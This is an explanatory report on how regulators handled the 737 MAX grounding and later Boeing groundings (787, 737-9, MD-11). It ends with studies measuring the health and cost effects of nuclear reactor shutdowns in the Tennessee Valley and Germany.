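When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, Boeing was promising to install new MCAS software across the fleet "in the coming weeks", according to Air Transport World. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) called it the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. It lasted so long because regulators widened their review from MCAS to the systems around it, found more faults, and had to repeat tests when Boeing changed the software again.

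### From one function to the whole system

The schedule slipped almost at once. On 1 April 2019 an FAA spokesman said Boeing needed time for "additional work" because of a continuing review of the flight control system, VOA reported. At the time, Boeing was changing when MCAS switched on and reset. The FAA (2020) wrote in its summary of the review that further testing led it to take "a broader approach" and look at how MCAS worked within the larger system that moves the stabiliser.

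In June 2019, testers simulated a broken microprocessor in one of the aircraft's flight control computers. As the stabiliser forced the nose down, the test pilot started the correct checklist, but the electric switches for moving the stabiliser did not respond, according to The Air Current. The pilot eventually recovered, but the FAA classed the result as catastrophic because the system had responded slowly. The BBC's *Boeing 737 Max* reported that the discovery was likely to delay test flights.

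The FAA considered this failure extremely unlikely, but still decided that a safe landing must not depend on how quickly a crew reacted to any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. This standard was much stricter than the one it applied in December 2018, when it let the MAX keep flying on the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would react in time.

Boeing responded with a design that used both flight control computers at once. Each computer works out its own stabiliser command and compares it with the other's. If the commands differ for a total of one second, the computer that detects the difference can block the other's commands and take over. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) dates the first round of failure tests on this design to November 2019 and the last to August 2020. During Boeing's test flights, a warning light came on because the two computers were receiving slightly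 different data, so Boeing had to revise the software again.

The review also found that some of the stabiliser's wires ran too close together, so a short circuit could have moved the stabiliser without a command. The wiring broke a 2007 rule on separating wires, which applied to the MAX but not to earlier 737s. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote that the original certification should have eliminated the risk. If an angle-of-attack sensor fails, pilots must eventually use the checklist for unreliable airspeed readings. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) also describes simulator sessions which confirmed that this checklist gave crews too much to do.

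Training requirements changed the most. In early 2019 an FAA board tested the first version of the new software in simulators, found that the MAX handled like the older 737, and concluded that pilots needed only ground training. That conclusion was provisional and assumed that Boeing would make no further changes to the software. In January 2020 Boeing, which had long resisted simulator training, recommended it. The FAA and its foreign counterparts agreed after their own tests that September.

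The pandemic made the work somewhat harder by limiting EASA's access to Boeing's engineering simulator, but most of the work that lengthened the grounding had begun before 2020. The FAA estimated that it spent more than 60,000 hours on its own part.

### What each condition was for

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) set the conditions for returning each aircraft to service. A separate FAA report set the training requirement that US airline pilots had to meet before flying the MAX.

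| Condition | Fault or risk it addressed |
|---|---|
| New flight control software | One false sensor reading could trigger MCAS repeatedly; a computer fault could also move the stabiliser |
| New display software | The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge |
| Eight new or revised crew procedures | Both crews had faced a moving stabiliser and several warnings at once |
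| Rerouted stabiliser wiring | A short circuit could move the stabiliser |
| A test of both angle-of-attack sensors | The Lion Air jet had a badly calibrated replacement sensor, which nobody had noticed |
| An operational readiness flight | A final check of each aircraft before it carried passengers |
| Stricter limits on flying with broken equipment | Airlines could previously fly with only one flight control computer working |
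| Ground and simulator training | Pilots had not learned how MCAS worked or practised handling its failure |

On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor showed an angle of 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3, a difference of 59.2 degrees. The new software compares the two readings once the flaps are up. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. It would therefore have stopped MCAS from acting on the left sensor's reading.

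For smaller differences, the software uses the middle value among the two current readings and its previous result. If the readings are 1 and 4 and the previous result was 2, it uses 2. This reduces the effect of a sensor whose reading swings back and forth.

If both sensors show a high angle of attack, MCAS can still lower the nose, but it can't do so again until the angle has fallen. It must also stop before the pilots would need more than the control column to keep the aircraft level.

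MCAS can still rely on a single sensor in one situation, when the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other sensor and the software ignores it. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. Even then, MCAS could move the stabiliser by no more than 2.5 degrees.

### Who checked the work

The FAA had let Boeing employees approve much of the original MAX design on its behalf. For the return to service, it made every finding on the MCAS and display changes itself. It also took back the job of certifying each newly built MAX, its administrator, Dickson, told Congress in December 2019 (FreightWaves, *FAA won't recertify 737 MAX until 2020, administrator says*).

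The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined the 737 MAX's original certification, although people often cite it as a check on the repaired aircraft. Its members came from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign regulators, including China's. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), noted that the FAA had not created the team to inform its decision on the MAX's return. The team found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. It also reported signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA, and warned that a complex aircraft could comply with every rule and still be unsafe. The FAA said it had addressed all the recommendations that applied to the MAX before the aircraft returned to service.

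The Technical Advisory Board examined the repairs. Its members came from NASA, the Air Force, a government transport research centre and parts of the FAA that had not worked on the original certification, so it was independent of the team that had approved MCAS but not of the FAA. It set 11 tasks that Boeing or the FAA had to complete before the aircraft returned to service. These included dealing with the microprocessor failure and explaining an error in Boeing's analysis of how faults could combine to cause an accident. The board accepted the results of all 11.

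The FAA and Boeing flew the certification tests in the week of 29 June 2020. In September, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met at London's Gatwick Airport to try out the new procedures and training with airline pilots of varied experience. This partly corrected Boeing's earlier reliance on assumptions about how crews would behave. The sessions led to three possible improvements to the airspeed checklist.

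Public comment had less effect. The FAA received about 230 submissions on its proposed directive, but the final version differed only in minor ways, including simpler wording in one checklist and a corrected typing error in another. Dickson, a former airline pilot, had promised not to approve the MAX until he would put his own family on it (Shepardson, 2019), and on 30 September he flew it for two hours. The flight may have reassured passengers, but two hours was too short to reveal much about rare failures.

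### Boeing's forecasts and the FAA's rebuke

In July 2019 Boeing began forecasting that the FAA would approve the MAX in the last quarter of the year. Boeing first gave this date to support its financial projections, according to Aviation Week's *FAA To Boeing*. On 11 November the company said approval could come in December. Three days later FAA Administrator Steve Dickson told his staff in a memo to "take whatever time is needed".

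On 12 December 2019, FAA Administrator Steve Dickson met Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. The FAA told Congress in an email, quoted in Central Florida Public Media's *FAA chief pushes back on Boeing pressure to return 737 MAX jets* (2019), that Boeing's schedule was "not realistic", and that Dickson was more concerned about a perception that the company's public statements were "designed to force FAA into taking quicker action". Dickson told Muilenburg to focus on the quality and timeliness of the data Boeing was submitting. Boeing's board dismissed Muilenburg 11 days after the meeting.

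There is little sign that the forecasts hurried the FAA, which took another 11 months. Boeing caused some of that delay, since the FAA could not approve analyses that the company had not finished. Boeing submitted its final design documents only on 16 October 2020, and the FAA issued the design approval a month later.

### The families' objections

When the FAA lifted the grounding, Dickson said he had "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft. Flying reported that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose great-niece died on the Ethiopian flight, criticised the review and what they saw as the agency's close ties to Boeing.

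Families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight had also objected to the design when the FAA asked for comments. They and others questioned whether the MAX was safe and legal if it needed MCAS to meet the rules but could lose it after a sensor failure. The rules require the control column to become harder to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, and MCAS adds that resistance. If the new software disables MCAS after a sensor failure, the column loses the added resistance.

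The FAA answered that an aircraft must meet the handling rules when everything works, but only has to be able to fly and land safely after a failure. It compared MCAS to an engine. A twin-engine airliner must be able to land on one engine, but it isn't expected to perform as well as it does on two. If MCAS failed, pilots could still lower the nose by pushing the column forward, and mechanics had to repair the system before the next flight. EASA found in its own test flights that the MAX remained stable without MCAS, which supported the FAA's position.

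This is a good answer on safety, but it will not satisfy people who think Boeing should have designed an aircraft that did not need MCAS. The FAA's job was only to decide whether the design met its rules.

### What Europe and Canada added

Many countries had followed the FAA's lead for decades, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020). This time, Canada and the European Union waited two months longer than the FAA to clear the plane and wrote their own directives.

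Canada and EASA disagreed with the FAA most clearly over the stick shaker, the stall warning in the control column. A false sensor reading can keep it shaking for a whole flight. Canada and EASA let pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker, and Canada required coloured caps so pilots could find the right one. Canada thought silencing it would reduce the crew's workload. The FAA rejected the idea because it judged that pulling a breaker in flight was riskier than the distraction.

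Transport Canada's *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements to allow for the return* (2021) describes a legally binding order on pilot training. The department had spent more than 15,000 hours on its review. It said its extra requirements did not mean that a MAX with the American configuration was unsafe, and it let foreign airlines fly planes with that configuration into Canada.

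EASA went further because it had examined more of the aircraft. In April 2019 it told the FAA that it would look beyond MCAS for similar weaknesses in the autopilot, displays, air data and other systems that had changed since the previous 737. It found no further danger that called for keeping the MAX grounded, but it imposed two limits:

- It banned a type of approach that requires very accurate navigation, because Boeing had not run suitable tests of how sensor failures would affect it.
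- It raised the minimum height for using the autopilot, after deciding to allow pilots one second to recognise a fault instead of half a second.

Boeing also promised EASA that it would make further improvements after the MAX returned to service. It would develop a more reliable source of angle-of-attack data for the 737-10, a larger version still awaiting approval, and then fit it to every MAX in service. It would also have the cockpit's warning system assessed within 12 months. EASA's decision to let this work wait is defensible, since the new software had already dealt with the immediate danger. But it meant EASA could no longer use the grounding to make Boeing finish the work.

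### Why China waited until 2023

China was the first country to ground the MAX and among the last to fly it again. Its regulator said it must approve the design changes, pilots must be properly trained, and the accident investigations must reach clear conclusions. The last condition was stricter than the American and European terms. The FAA and EASA relied on interim findings about the Ethiopian crash. Investigators did not publish their final report on that crash until December 2022.

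The Chinese regulator approved the technical changes in December 2021, after its own test flight. China Southern did not carry passengers on the MAX until 13 January 2023, so the last 13 months of the delay had causes other than doubts about the repairs. Pandemic restrictions, most of which China lifted only weeks before the China Southern flight, had reduced the need for aircraft. Poor relations with the United States probably contributed too, though the regulator never said so. The crash of an older 737 in southern China in March 2022, which killed 132 people, may also have made officials more cautious.

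### The certification law of December 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act a month after the FAA lifted the grounding. Several of its provisions dealt with failures in the original approval of the MAX:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it lets the company's employees approve a critical system.
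- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and their managers face penalties for interfering with them.
- Large manufacturers must run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

Congress kept the practice of delegating approvals to manufacturers, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review had considered acceptable if the FAA supervised it properly. At the December 2019 meeting, Dickson had urged Boeing to improve its internal safety monitoring. The FAA at the time required safety management systems only of airlines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing CEO chastised by FAA chief as American pushes off return* (2019). The agency did not finish the rule for manufacturers until 2024.

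The law also barred the FAA, after two years, from approving any new airliner without a modern crew alerting system. Boeing missed this deadline with the 737-7 and 737-10, and in December 2022 Congress exempted both. In return, it required Boeing to fit the improved angle-of-attack system to the 737-10, and airlines to add it to their existing MAX aircraft within three years of the 737-10's approval. They must also give pilots a way to silence a false stall warning, an option the FAA had refused to include in 2020.

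### The aircraft and the company since

No 737 MAX crashed fatally in the four years after the FAA lifted the grounding. Before the grounding, two had crashed in roughly 285 aircraft-years (one aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year), assuming the fleet grew steadily between the known totals. An estimate of 400 aircraft flying for three of the four years since, which is well below the real number, gives 1,200 aircraft-years. At the earlier rate, about eight aircraft would have crashed in that time.

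The aircraft is clearly much safer than its early record suggested. But the FAA's December 2018 estimate implied only about 0.1 crashes in 1,200 aircraft-years even with MCAS unrepaired, so a clean record is weak evidence that the repairs achieved the very low risk regulators expect. The design is better evidence, because a single false reading can no longer set off the sequence that caused both crashes.

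The return conditions did much less to change Boeing. They covered software, wiring, procedures and training, but not how the company was run. The NRC had made better management a condition of restarting Peach Bottom, and at Millstone it had required outsiders to check whether employees felt safe raising concerns. The FAA required nothing similar of Boeing before the MAX could fly again. It did propose fines of $5.4 million and $19.68 million in early 2020 over defective or unapproved parts on 737s, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

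Regulators had reason to ask for more. EASA concluded that the faults in how Boeing developed MCAS "were not an isolated case". When its pilots tried other failures in a simulator, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA required Boeing to improve its safety analysis, but planned to check the improvements when it reviewed the 737-10.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737-9 in flight because of a manufacturing error. The next month, an expert review that Congress had ordered in the 2020 law reported a "disconnect" over safety between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees.

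## Groundings after a single event: the Boeing 787, 737-9 and MD-11, 2013–2026

The FAA has grounded three other Boeing aircraft since 2013 without waiting for a second crash. It grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery failures that killed nobody, and most 737-9s in January 2024 after one lost a panel in flight. In November 2025 it grounded the MD-11, and then the older DC-10, after a UPS freighter lost an engine on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 15 people. The 787, 737-9 and MD-11 all returned to service before the NTSB had finished investigating.

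### Two battery failures on the 787

The 787 carries two large lithium-ion batteries. One starts a small engine in the tail that supplies power on the ground, and the other backs up the flight systems. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Four days later the FAA announced a review of the aircraft's design, but the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, said he would have no reservations about flying on a 787.

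On 16 January 2013, a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. All Nippon stopped flying all 17 of its 787s and Japan Airlines all seven of its own, according to Scientific American's *Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Could Turn Boeing Dreamliner into a Nightmare*. Together they had almost half of the 50 then in service. About a day after the landing, the FAA grounded the six 787s flown by United, the only US operator. Airlines had to show that the batteries were safe before flying the 787 again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA regulators ground all Boeing 787 Dreamliners* (2013).

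Boeing had predicted that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB's chairman, Deborah Hersman, pointed out in February that the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. At Boeing's predicted rate, the expected number of failures in that time was:

100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.01

Two failures had happened, at least 200 times as many as expected. If the prediction had been right, the chance of at least one failure would have been about 1 in 100, which was already a reason for suspicion, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 20,000. The FAA could therefore conclude that the safety case was wrong without knowing what had started either failure.

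Part of the mistake was about whether a failure would spread among a battery's eight cells. Boeing's tests had suggested that a short circuit in one cell would not set off the others, but in Boston such a short circuit overheated the neighbouring cells until they failed too.

The FAA's order required airlines to modify the battery system, or take "other actions", using a method approved by one of its offices, but no such method existed yet. A columnist for AIN thought the grounding was prudent, but argued that the FAA should have acted against the type certificate, its approval of the design, because the order named no inspection or repair. The choice made little practical difference to the airlines, which could not fly the 787 until the FAA approved a remedy. But the order left the 787's type certificate in force, whereas the FAA had suspended the DC-10's in 1979.

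### Accepting containment without a cause

In April 2013 the FAA replaced its grounding order with one that required new batteries and chargers, an enclosure around each battery, and new ducts. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the 787s began returning to service while investigators were still looking for the cause of the Boston fire.

Boeing had added insulation between the cells and changed the charger to make a failure less likely. If a battery failed anyway, the enclosure, a steel box, would limit the oxygen available to a fire, and a pipe would carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. Boeing had considered about 80 possible causes of a failure, but any failure, whatever its cause, would produce heat, smoke and flammable gas. Engineers could test whether the box contained these by making a battery fail on purpose.

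The FAA's decision was reasonable because the greatest danger was a fire spreading through an aircraft far from an airport. Containment does not stop batteries from failing, however, and an aircraft that loses one also loses some of its backup power. In January 2014 a battery cell failed in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, but the other seven cells in the battery did not. When the NTSB finished its investigation late that year, it blamed the Boston fire on an internal short circuit but could not say for certain what had caused it. Waiting for the investigation to finish would have kept the 787 on the ground for at least another 19 months without giving the FAA a full explanation.

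### The panel that came off a 737-9

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 lost a door plug shortly after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the space where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. The cabin lost pressure, but the pilots returned to Portland and landed safely with all 171 passengers and six crew members, according to American Machinist.

Alaska grounded all 65 of its 737-9s that night. The next day it cleared 18 whose plugs mechanics had recently inspected during heavy maintenance, according to Flightradar24, but it took them out of service again after the FAA acted. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2024), issued on 6 January, warned that losing a plug could injure people or cause a loss of control. It barred each affected aircraft from flying until the airline had inspected it and corrected any faults.

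The order covered about 171 aircraft worldwide. Airlines could keep flying 737-9s that had an exit door instead of the plug, and all other versions of the 737 MAX. The halt was much narrower than the one in 2019, when the suspect software was on the entire MAX fleet.

The older 737-900ER had an identical plug, but the FAA did not ground it. Some airlines had checked theirs and reported "findings with bolts", and on 21 January the FAA encouraged the others to inspect theirs, though ch-aviation noted that these checks were not mandatory. The FAA's reason was that the 737-900ER had flown more than 11 million hours without trouble from its plugs. That record is good evidence that the design was sound, but weaker evidence that workers had fitted every plug correctly.

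The 737-9 inspections took longer to arrange than to carry out. Boeing proposed a method on 8 January, according to the FAA's *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51*. The FAA wanted revisions and withheld final approval until it had results from the first 40 aircraft. It approved the final instructions on 24 January. Mechanics had to examine the plugs, bolts, guide tracks and fittings, retighten fasteners and repair any damage. Alaska resumed 737-9 flights on 26 January and United a day later.

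On the day the FAA approved the inspections, it separately barred Boeing from raising production of the 737 MAX, which in practice capped it at 38 aircraft a month, until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control. In February the NTSB reported that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place appeared to have been missing when the aircraft left the factory, where workers had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets.

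Separating the two measures let airlines fly the aircraft they had checked while the FAA kept some leverage over Boeing. The FAA had largely given up that leverage when it returned the MAX to service in 2020. The cap had little effect on Boeing at first, because the company built fewer than 38 MAXs a month for most of 2024. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

### An engine lost in Louisville

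On 4 November 2025, the left engine and pylon came off UPS Flight 2976 as it took off for Honolulu. The MD-11 rose about 30 feet and crashed in an industrial area, killing its three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The accident resembled the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago, but investigators found fatigue in a bearing rather than the forklift damage found in 1979.

UPS grounded its MD-11s late on 7 November on the recommendation of Boeing, which had bought the plane's maker, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997 (Brennan, Katz and FitzGerald, 2025, *FAA Orders Grounding of MD-11 Planes After Kentucky Crash*). The FAA made the grounding mandatory the next day. On 14 November it added the DC-10 and the MD-10, a modernised DC-10, because their pylons were similar. The FAA said that 167 US-registered aircraft were affected and that the cause was still under investigation. Many of the older aircraft were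 already in storage. ch-aviation reported that only seven DC-10s were active in the United States, four of them with the firefighting company 10 Tanker.

As with the 787, the orders demanded an inspection by a method the FAA had yet to approve.

The failed bearing is a steel ball inside a ring, called a race, at the back of the pylon. Two metal lugs hold the race, and a bolt through the ball attaches them to the wing. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, from January 2026, reported that the race had split in two. Fatigue cracks had started all the way around a groove inside the race and covered about 75 per cent of the fracture surface. The rest had broken from overload.

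A broken race can change how the load is shared between the lugs and damage them. According to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), Boeing had assumed that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine on. In Louisville, both lugs had fatigue cracks and broke.

The NTSB presented this evidence at a hearing on 19 and 20 May 2026 but left the probable cause for its final report. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, wrote in July that the report might not appear until late 2026 or early 2027.

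### Warnings that stayed advisory

Investigators found ten earlier failures of these bearings on MD-11s. Airlines and repair companies had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two of the failures were reported to both. Neither Boeing nor the FAA received a report of the most recent one, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Boeing received its first report of a broken race, which had also bent a lug |
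| September 2007 | A repair company found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft with 6,058 cycles (take-offs and landings); Boeing decided this was "not a safety issue" |
| May 2008 | Boeing recommended a redesigned bearing in a service letter that did not mention the cracked lug |
| February 2011 | Boeing revised the letter after more failures, again without mentioning lug damage |
| 2014 | Boeing applied to delay the first detailed structural inspection from 19,900 cycles to 29,260; the FAA agreed |

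A service letter is advice that airlines can ignore. UPS reviewed both versions and decided it did not need to do more, and mechanics later told investigators they had not known about the 2011 letter, according to Claims Journal (2026). Boeing had added a better inspection to the maintenance manual but not to the maintenance schedule, where it would have been compulsory. The aircraft that crashed had flown 21,043 cycles, so it would already have been due for the detailed structural inspection under the original limit.

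UPS argues that it relied on Boeing's statements that the failures did not endanger flights and that existing inspections were enough. This defence is substantial because Boeing knew about the lug damage and left it out of both letters. Boeing also had an older warning from McDonnell Douglas, which in 1980 described the failure of this kind of bearing as a "safety of flight condition", according to Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

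The FAA's part is harder to judge. Its safety adviser Melanie Violette testified that the cracked lug found in 2007 was never reported through the formal process for reporting hazards, and that the agency might well have decided differently if it had been. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year through that process, and only 50 to 100 lead to airworthiness directives. An incident the manufacturer has marked as harmless is easy to miss among so many. But the FAA had also received reports directly from airlines, and it approved the longer inspection interval.

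After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken bearing races on three. A compulsory check of the fleet some years earlier would probably have found the problem too.

### Who flew the MD-11 again

The FAA approved Boeing's method for returning the MD-11 to service in early May 2026. Airlines must fit new bearings, replace them every 4,000 cycles and inspect the mounts more often. The new interval is about a third shorter than the 6,058 cycles on the aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007. That leaves some margin, but one early crack is weak evidence of when the next might appear.

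In April, Congressman Morgan McGarvey (2026), who represents Louisville, had urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. FedEx wanted its 29 aircraft back to meet rising demand for cargo and had worked with Boeing on the new part, according to Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. FedEx flew the first commercial services on 10 May. AirlineGeeks' *FedEx* reported that nearly two months later the company had four MD-11s flying and expected the other 25 back before the end-of-year peak. Western Global, a smaller operator, resumed flights on 23 May, according to Air Data News. UPS had already retired its whole MD-11 fleet.

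### Whether regulators became quicker

| Aircraft | Time from event to FAA order | Share of the type covered | Days from order to first US commercial flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 787 | About a day after the second failure, nine days after the first | All | 124 |
| 737-9 | Less than a day | Those with the door plug, about four in five | 20 |
| MD-11 | Four days | All, with the DC-10 added six days later | 183 |

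After the Lion Air crash in 2018, the FAA let the 737 MAX fly for another 135 days. Its later orders are weak evidence that it learned from this, because it had already grounded the 787 within about a day in 2013, and it took four days to ground the MD-11 in 2025, even though airport cameras had filmed the engine coming off. That delay mattered less than it might have, because UPS had stopped flying the aircraft the day before the order.

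The faults were also easier to locate, since investigators could start from a burnt battery, a hole in a cabin wall or a missing engine. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the FAA had also located the MCAS fault quickly. But the agency had relied on pilots to handle that fault with a checklist, and no checklist could stop a door plug or an engine from coming off.

The best evidence that the FAA has changed since 2019 is that it grounded the 737-9 in 2024 and the MD-11 in 2025 after one event each, before anyone had established why the part had failed. In March 2019 it waited for data linking two crashes before grounding the MAX. But it had also grounded the 787 in 2013 without knowing the cause, so the 2019 MAX grounding may have been the exception.

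The length of each grounding depended mostly on the repair. Airlines could return a 737-9 to service by inspecting it and tightening or replacing a few parts. For the 787 and MD-11, Boeing first had to develop a remedy and persuade the FAA that it would work.

The MD-11 order also looks slower when measured from the first warning. FedEx reported a broken bearing race to the FAA in August 2007, 18 years before the agency grounded the aircraft.

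## What groundings and shutdowns cost, as measured

Researchers have measured the side effects of shutting reactors more closely than those of grounding aircraft. The most serious harm they have found from reactor shutdowns came from the coal that utilities burned instead. For aircraft, they have mostly measured what airlines, manufacturers and shareholders lost.

### More coal in the Tennessee Valley

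In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, shut both of its nuclear plants under pressure from the NRC. It shut Browns Ferry, in Alabama, in March, after trouble with the instruments that measured a reactor's water level. It shut Sequoyah, in Tennessee, in August, before NRC inspectors could audit it. Sequoyah stayed shut for more than three years and Browns Ferry for about five.

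Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, examined what replaced the lost electricity and how the change affected babies. *Nature Energy* published the final version in 2017. Using monthly output figures for the 18 months before and after the shutdown, he found that TVA's coal plants replaced the lost nuclear power roughly one for one. The Paradise plant in Kentucky supplied about a quarter of the increase, while several others hardly changed their output. He could therefore compare births in counties where coal burning rose with births near coal plants where it did not, about 56,000 in all.

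Airborne particles around Paradise rose by 27 per cent, according to a news report on climatechange.ie. Average birth weight there fell by 134 grams, about 4 per cent of the earlier average across the counties studied, and pregnancies were almost four days shorter.

The health result rests on that single county. Particle pollution rose about as much near another coal plant, Cumberland, but Severnini found no clear effect on births there. He suggests that particles harm babies only above about 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and only the Paradise area passed that level. Some other local change could also explain the result, and he controls for many factors but not smoking. A drought cut TVA's hydroelectric output by about a quarter in 1985, so the utility would probably have burned some of the extra coal even without the shutdowns, though he adjusted for rainfall.

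The effect also looks too large for the amount of pollution. Severnini acknowledges that it is at least twice what epidemiologists have found, and the true gap is probably wider. The epidemiologists measured fine particles, which are only part of the total he measured. Ten extra micrograms of all particles should therefore do less harm than ten of fine ones, but the conversion in the 2015 working version of his paper assumes they do more.

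He did not estimate the accident risk that the shutdown avoided. That risk may have been considerable at Sequoyah, where a TVA contractor had concluded that operators could not safely shut down the reactors in an accident.

### Germany's extra deaths

Germany's closures after Fukushima were much larger. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants, then used it to predict how much each plant would produce with and without the closures.

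On average, Germany lost 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, net imports about 10 and gas about 8, with most of the rest coming from lignite, a low-grade coal. The authors combined the extra output with each plant's reported emissions and existing estimates of the harm from air pollution, and arrived at about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year:

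| Effect of the closures | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Damage from carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher cost of producing or importing electricity | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less nuclear waste and accident risk | −0.2 |

The items do not add up exactly because of rounding. The largest item depends on valuing each death at $7.9 million. If each death is valued at about $3 million, an official estimate, the total falls to $6.4 billion.

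The number of deaths is also uncertain. As a check, the researchers used readings from pollution monitors near the plants and counted only people living within 20 kilometres. This gave about 540 deaths a year, valued at $4.3 billion. They describe this result as consistent with their higher estimate, though it is only half as large. They prefer the higher estimate because it covers more pollutants and follows pollution over longer distances.

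In the journal version of their paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the total to €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase* that this version used data up to 2019 and that the effects lasted throughout.

Two newer estimates of the deaths are very far apart. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, attribute 5,800 deaths to the closures since 2011. The campaign group behind WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* puts the figure at 24,000. Dividing each estimate by the extra carbon dioxide that goes with it shows where they differ:

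| Estimate | Extra carbon dioxide | Deaths | Deaths per million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues, 2020 version | 36 million tonnes a year | 1,100 a year | 30 |
| Pineda and colleagues | 230 million tonnes in total | 5,800 in total | 25 |
| WePlanet | About 950 million tonnes in total | 24,000 in total | 25 |

WePlanet values the extra carbon dioxide at €74 billion, at €78 a tonne, which implies about 950 million tonnes. All three estimates imply a similar number of deaths for a given amount of fossil fuel. They differ in how much fossil fuel Germany would have avoided by keeping its reactors, which nobody can observe. Computer simulations can give even smaller amounts. *Nuclear phase-out*, a 2025 review of the evidence, describes one in which running the reactors until 2038 would have saved only 45 to 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

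Defenders of the phase-out object that these comparisons ignore its effect on renewable energy. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that closing the reactors sped up German investment in renewables, which made clean technology cheaper worldwide, and that the criticism that the phase-out raised emissions therefore "does not seem valid". Jarvis and colleagues tested the domestic part of this argument by assuming that the phase-out had brought Germany an extra 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by 2017. Their estimate of the annual cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. They did not count savings in other countries, which could be large but are very hard to trace to one decision.

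### How likely an accident would have to be

Closing reactors also prevents accidents, so the deaths from coal have to be weighed against the chance of a disaster. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a disaster would have to be for the phase-out's benefits to equal its costs. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later than planned, giving a period of 21 years, and that an accident would cost $750 billion, the upper estimate for Fukushima.

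The same method works for the deaths alone:

1,100 deaths × $7.9 million ≈ $8.7 billion a year

$8.7 billion × 21 years ≈ $183 billion

$183 billion ÷ $750 billion ≈ 0.24

To balance the deaths from replacement power, Germany would have needed about a 24 per cent chance of a Fukushima-sized accident in those 21 years. Other starting figures give other thresholds:

| What the calculation counts | Cost a year | Break-even chance over 21 years |
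|---|---|---|
| All costs | $12 billion | About 33 per cent |
| Deaths, from reported emissions | $8.7 billion | 24 per cent |
| Deaths, from local pollution monitors | $4.3 billion | 12 per cent |

The actual chance of an accident was probably far below the thresholds in the table. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's reactors together have a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. If Germany's reactors, less than 4 per cent of the total, were as dangerous as the average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was at most about 1 per cent. The lowest threshold in the table is about 12 times higher.

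An accident in a crowded part of Germany might cost more than Fukushima did, but at a probability of 1 per cent it would have to cost about $9 trillion to balance even the lower estimate of deaths. The calculation also assumes that replacement power would do the same harm every year until 2032, which is too pessimistic if renewables were going to replace coal anyway. With the journal version's lower costs, the threshold probability for all costs falls to roughly 10 to 25 per cent, still well above the estimated risk.

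A government might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as households do when they buy insurance. The authors accept this in principle but think the risk aversion would have to be extreme. They suspect that people overestimate the danger because a nuclear accident is easier to see, and to blame on a particular plant, than deaths from air pollution.

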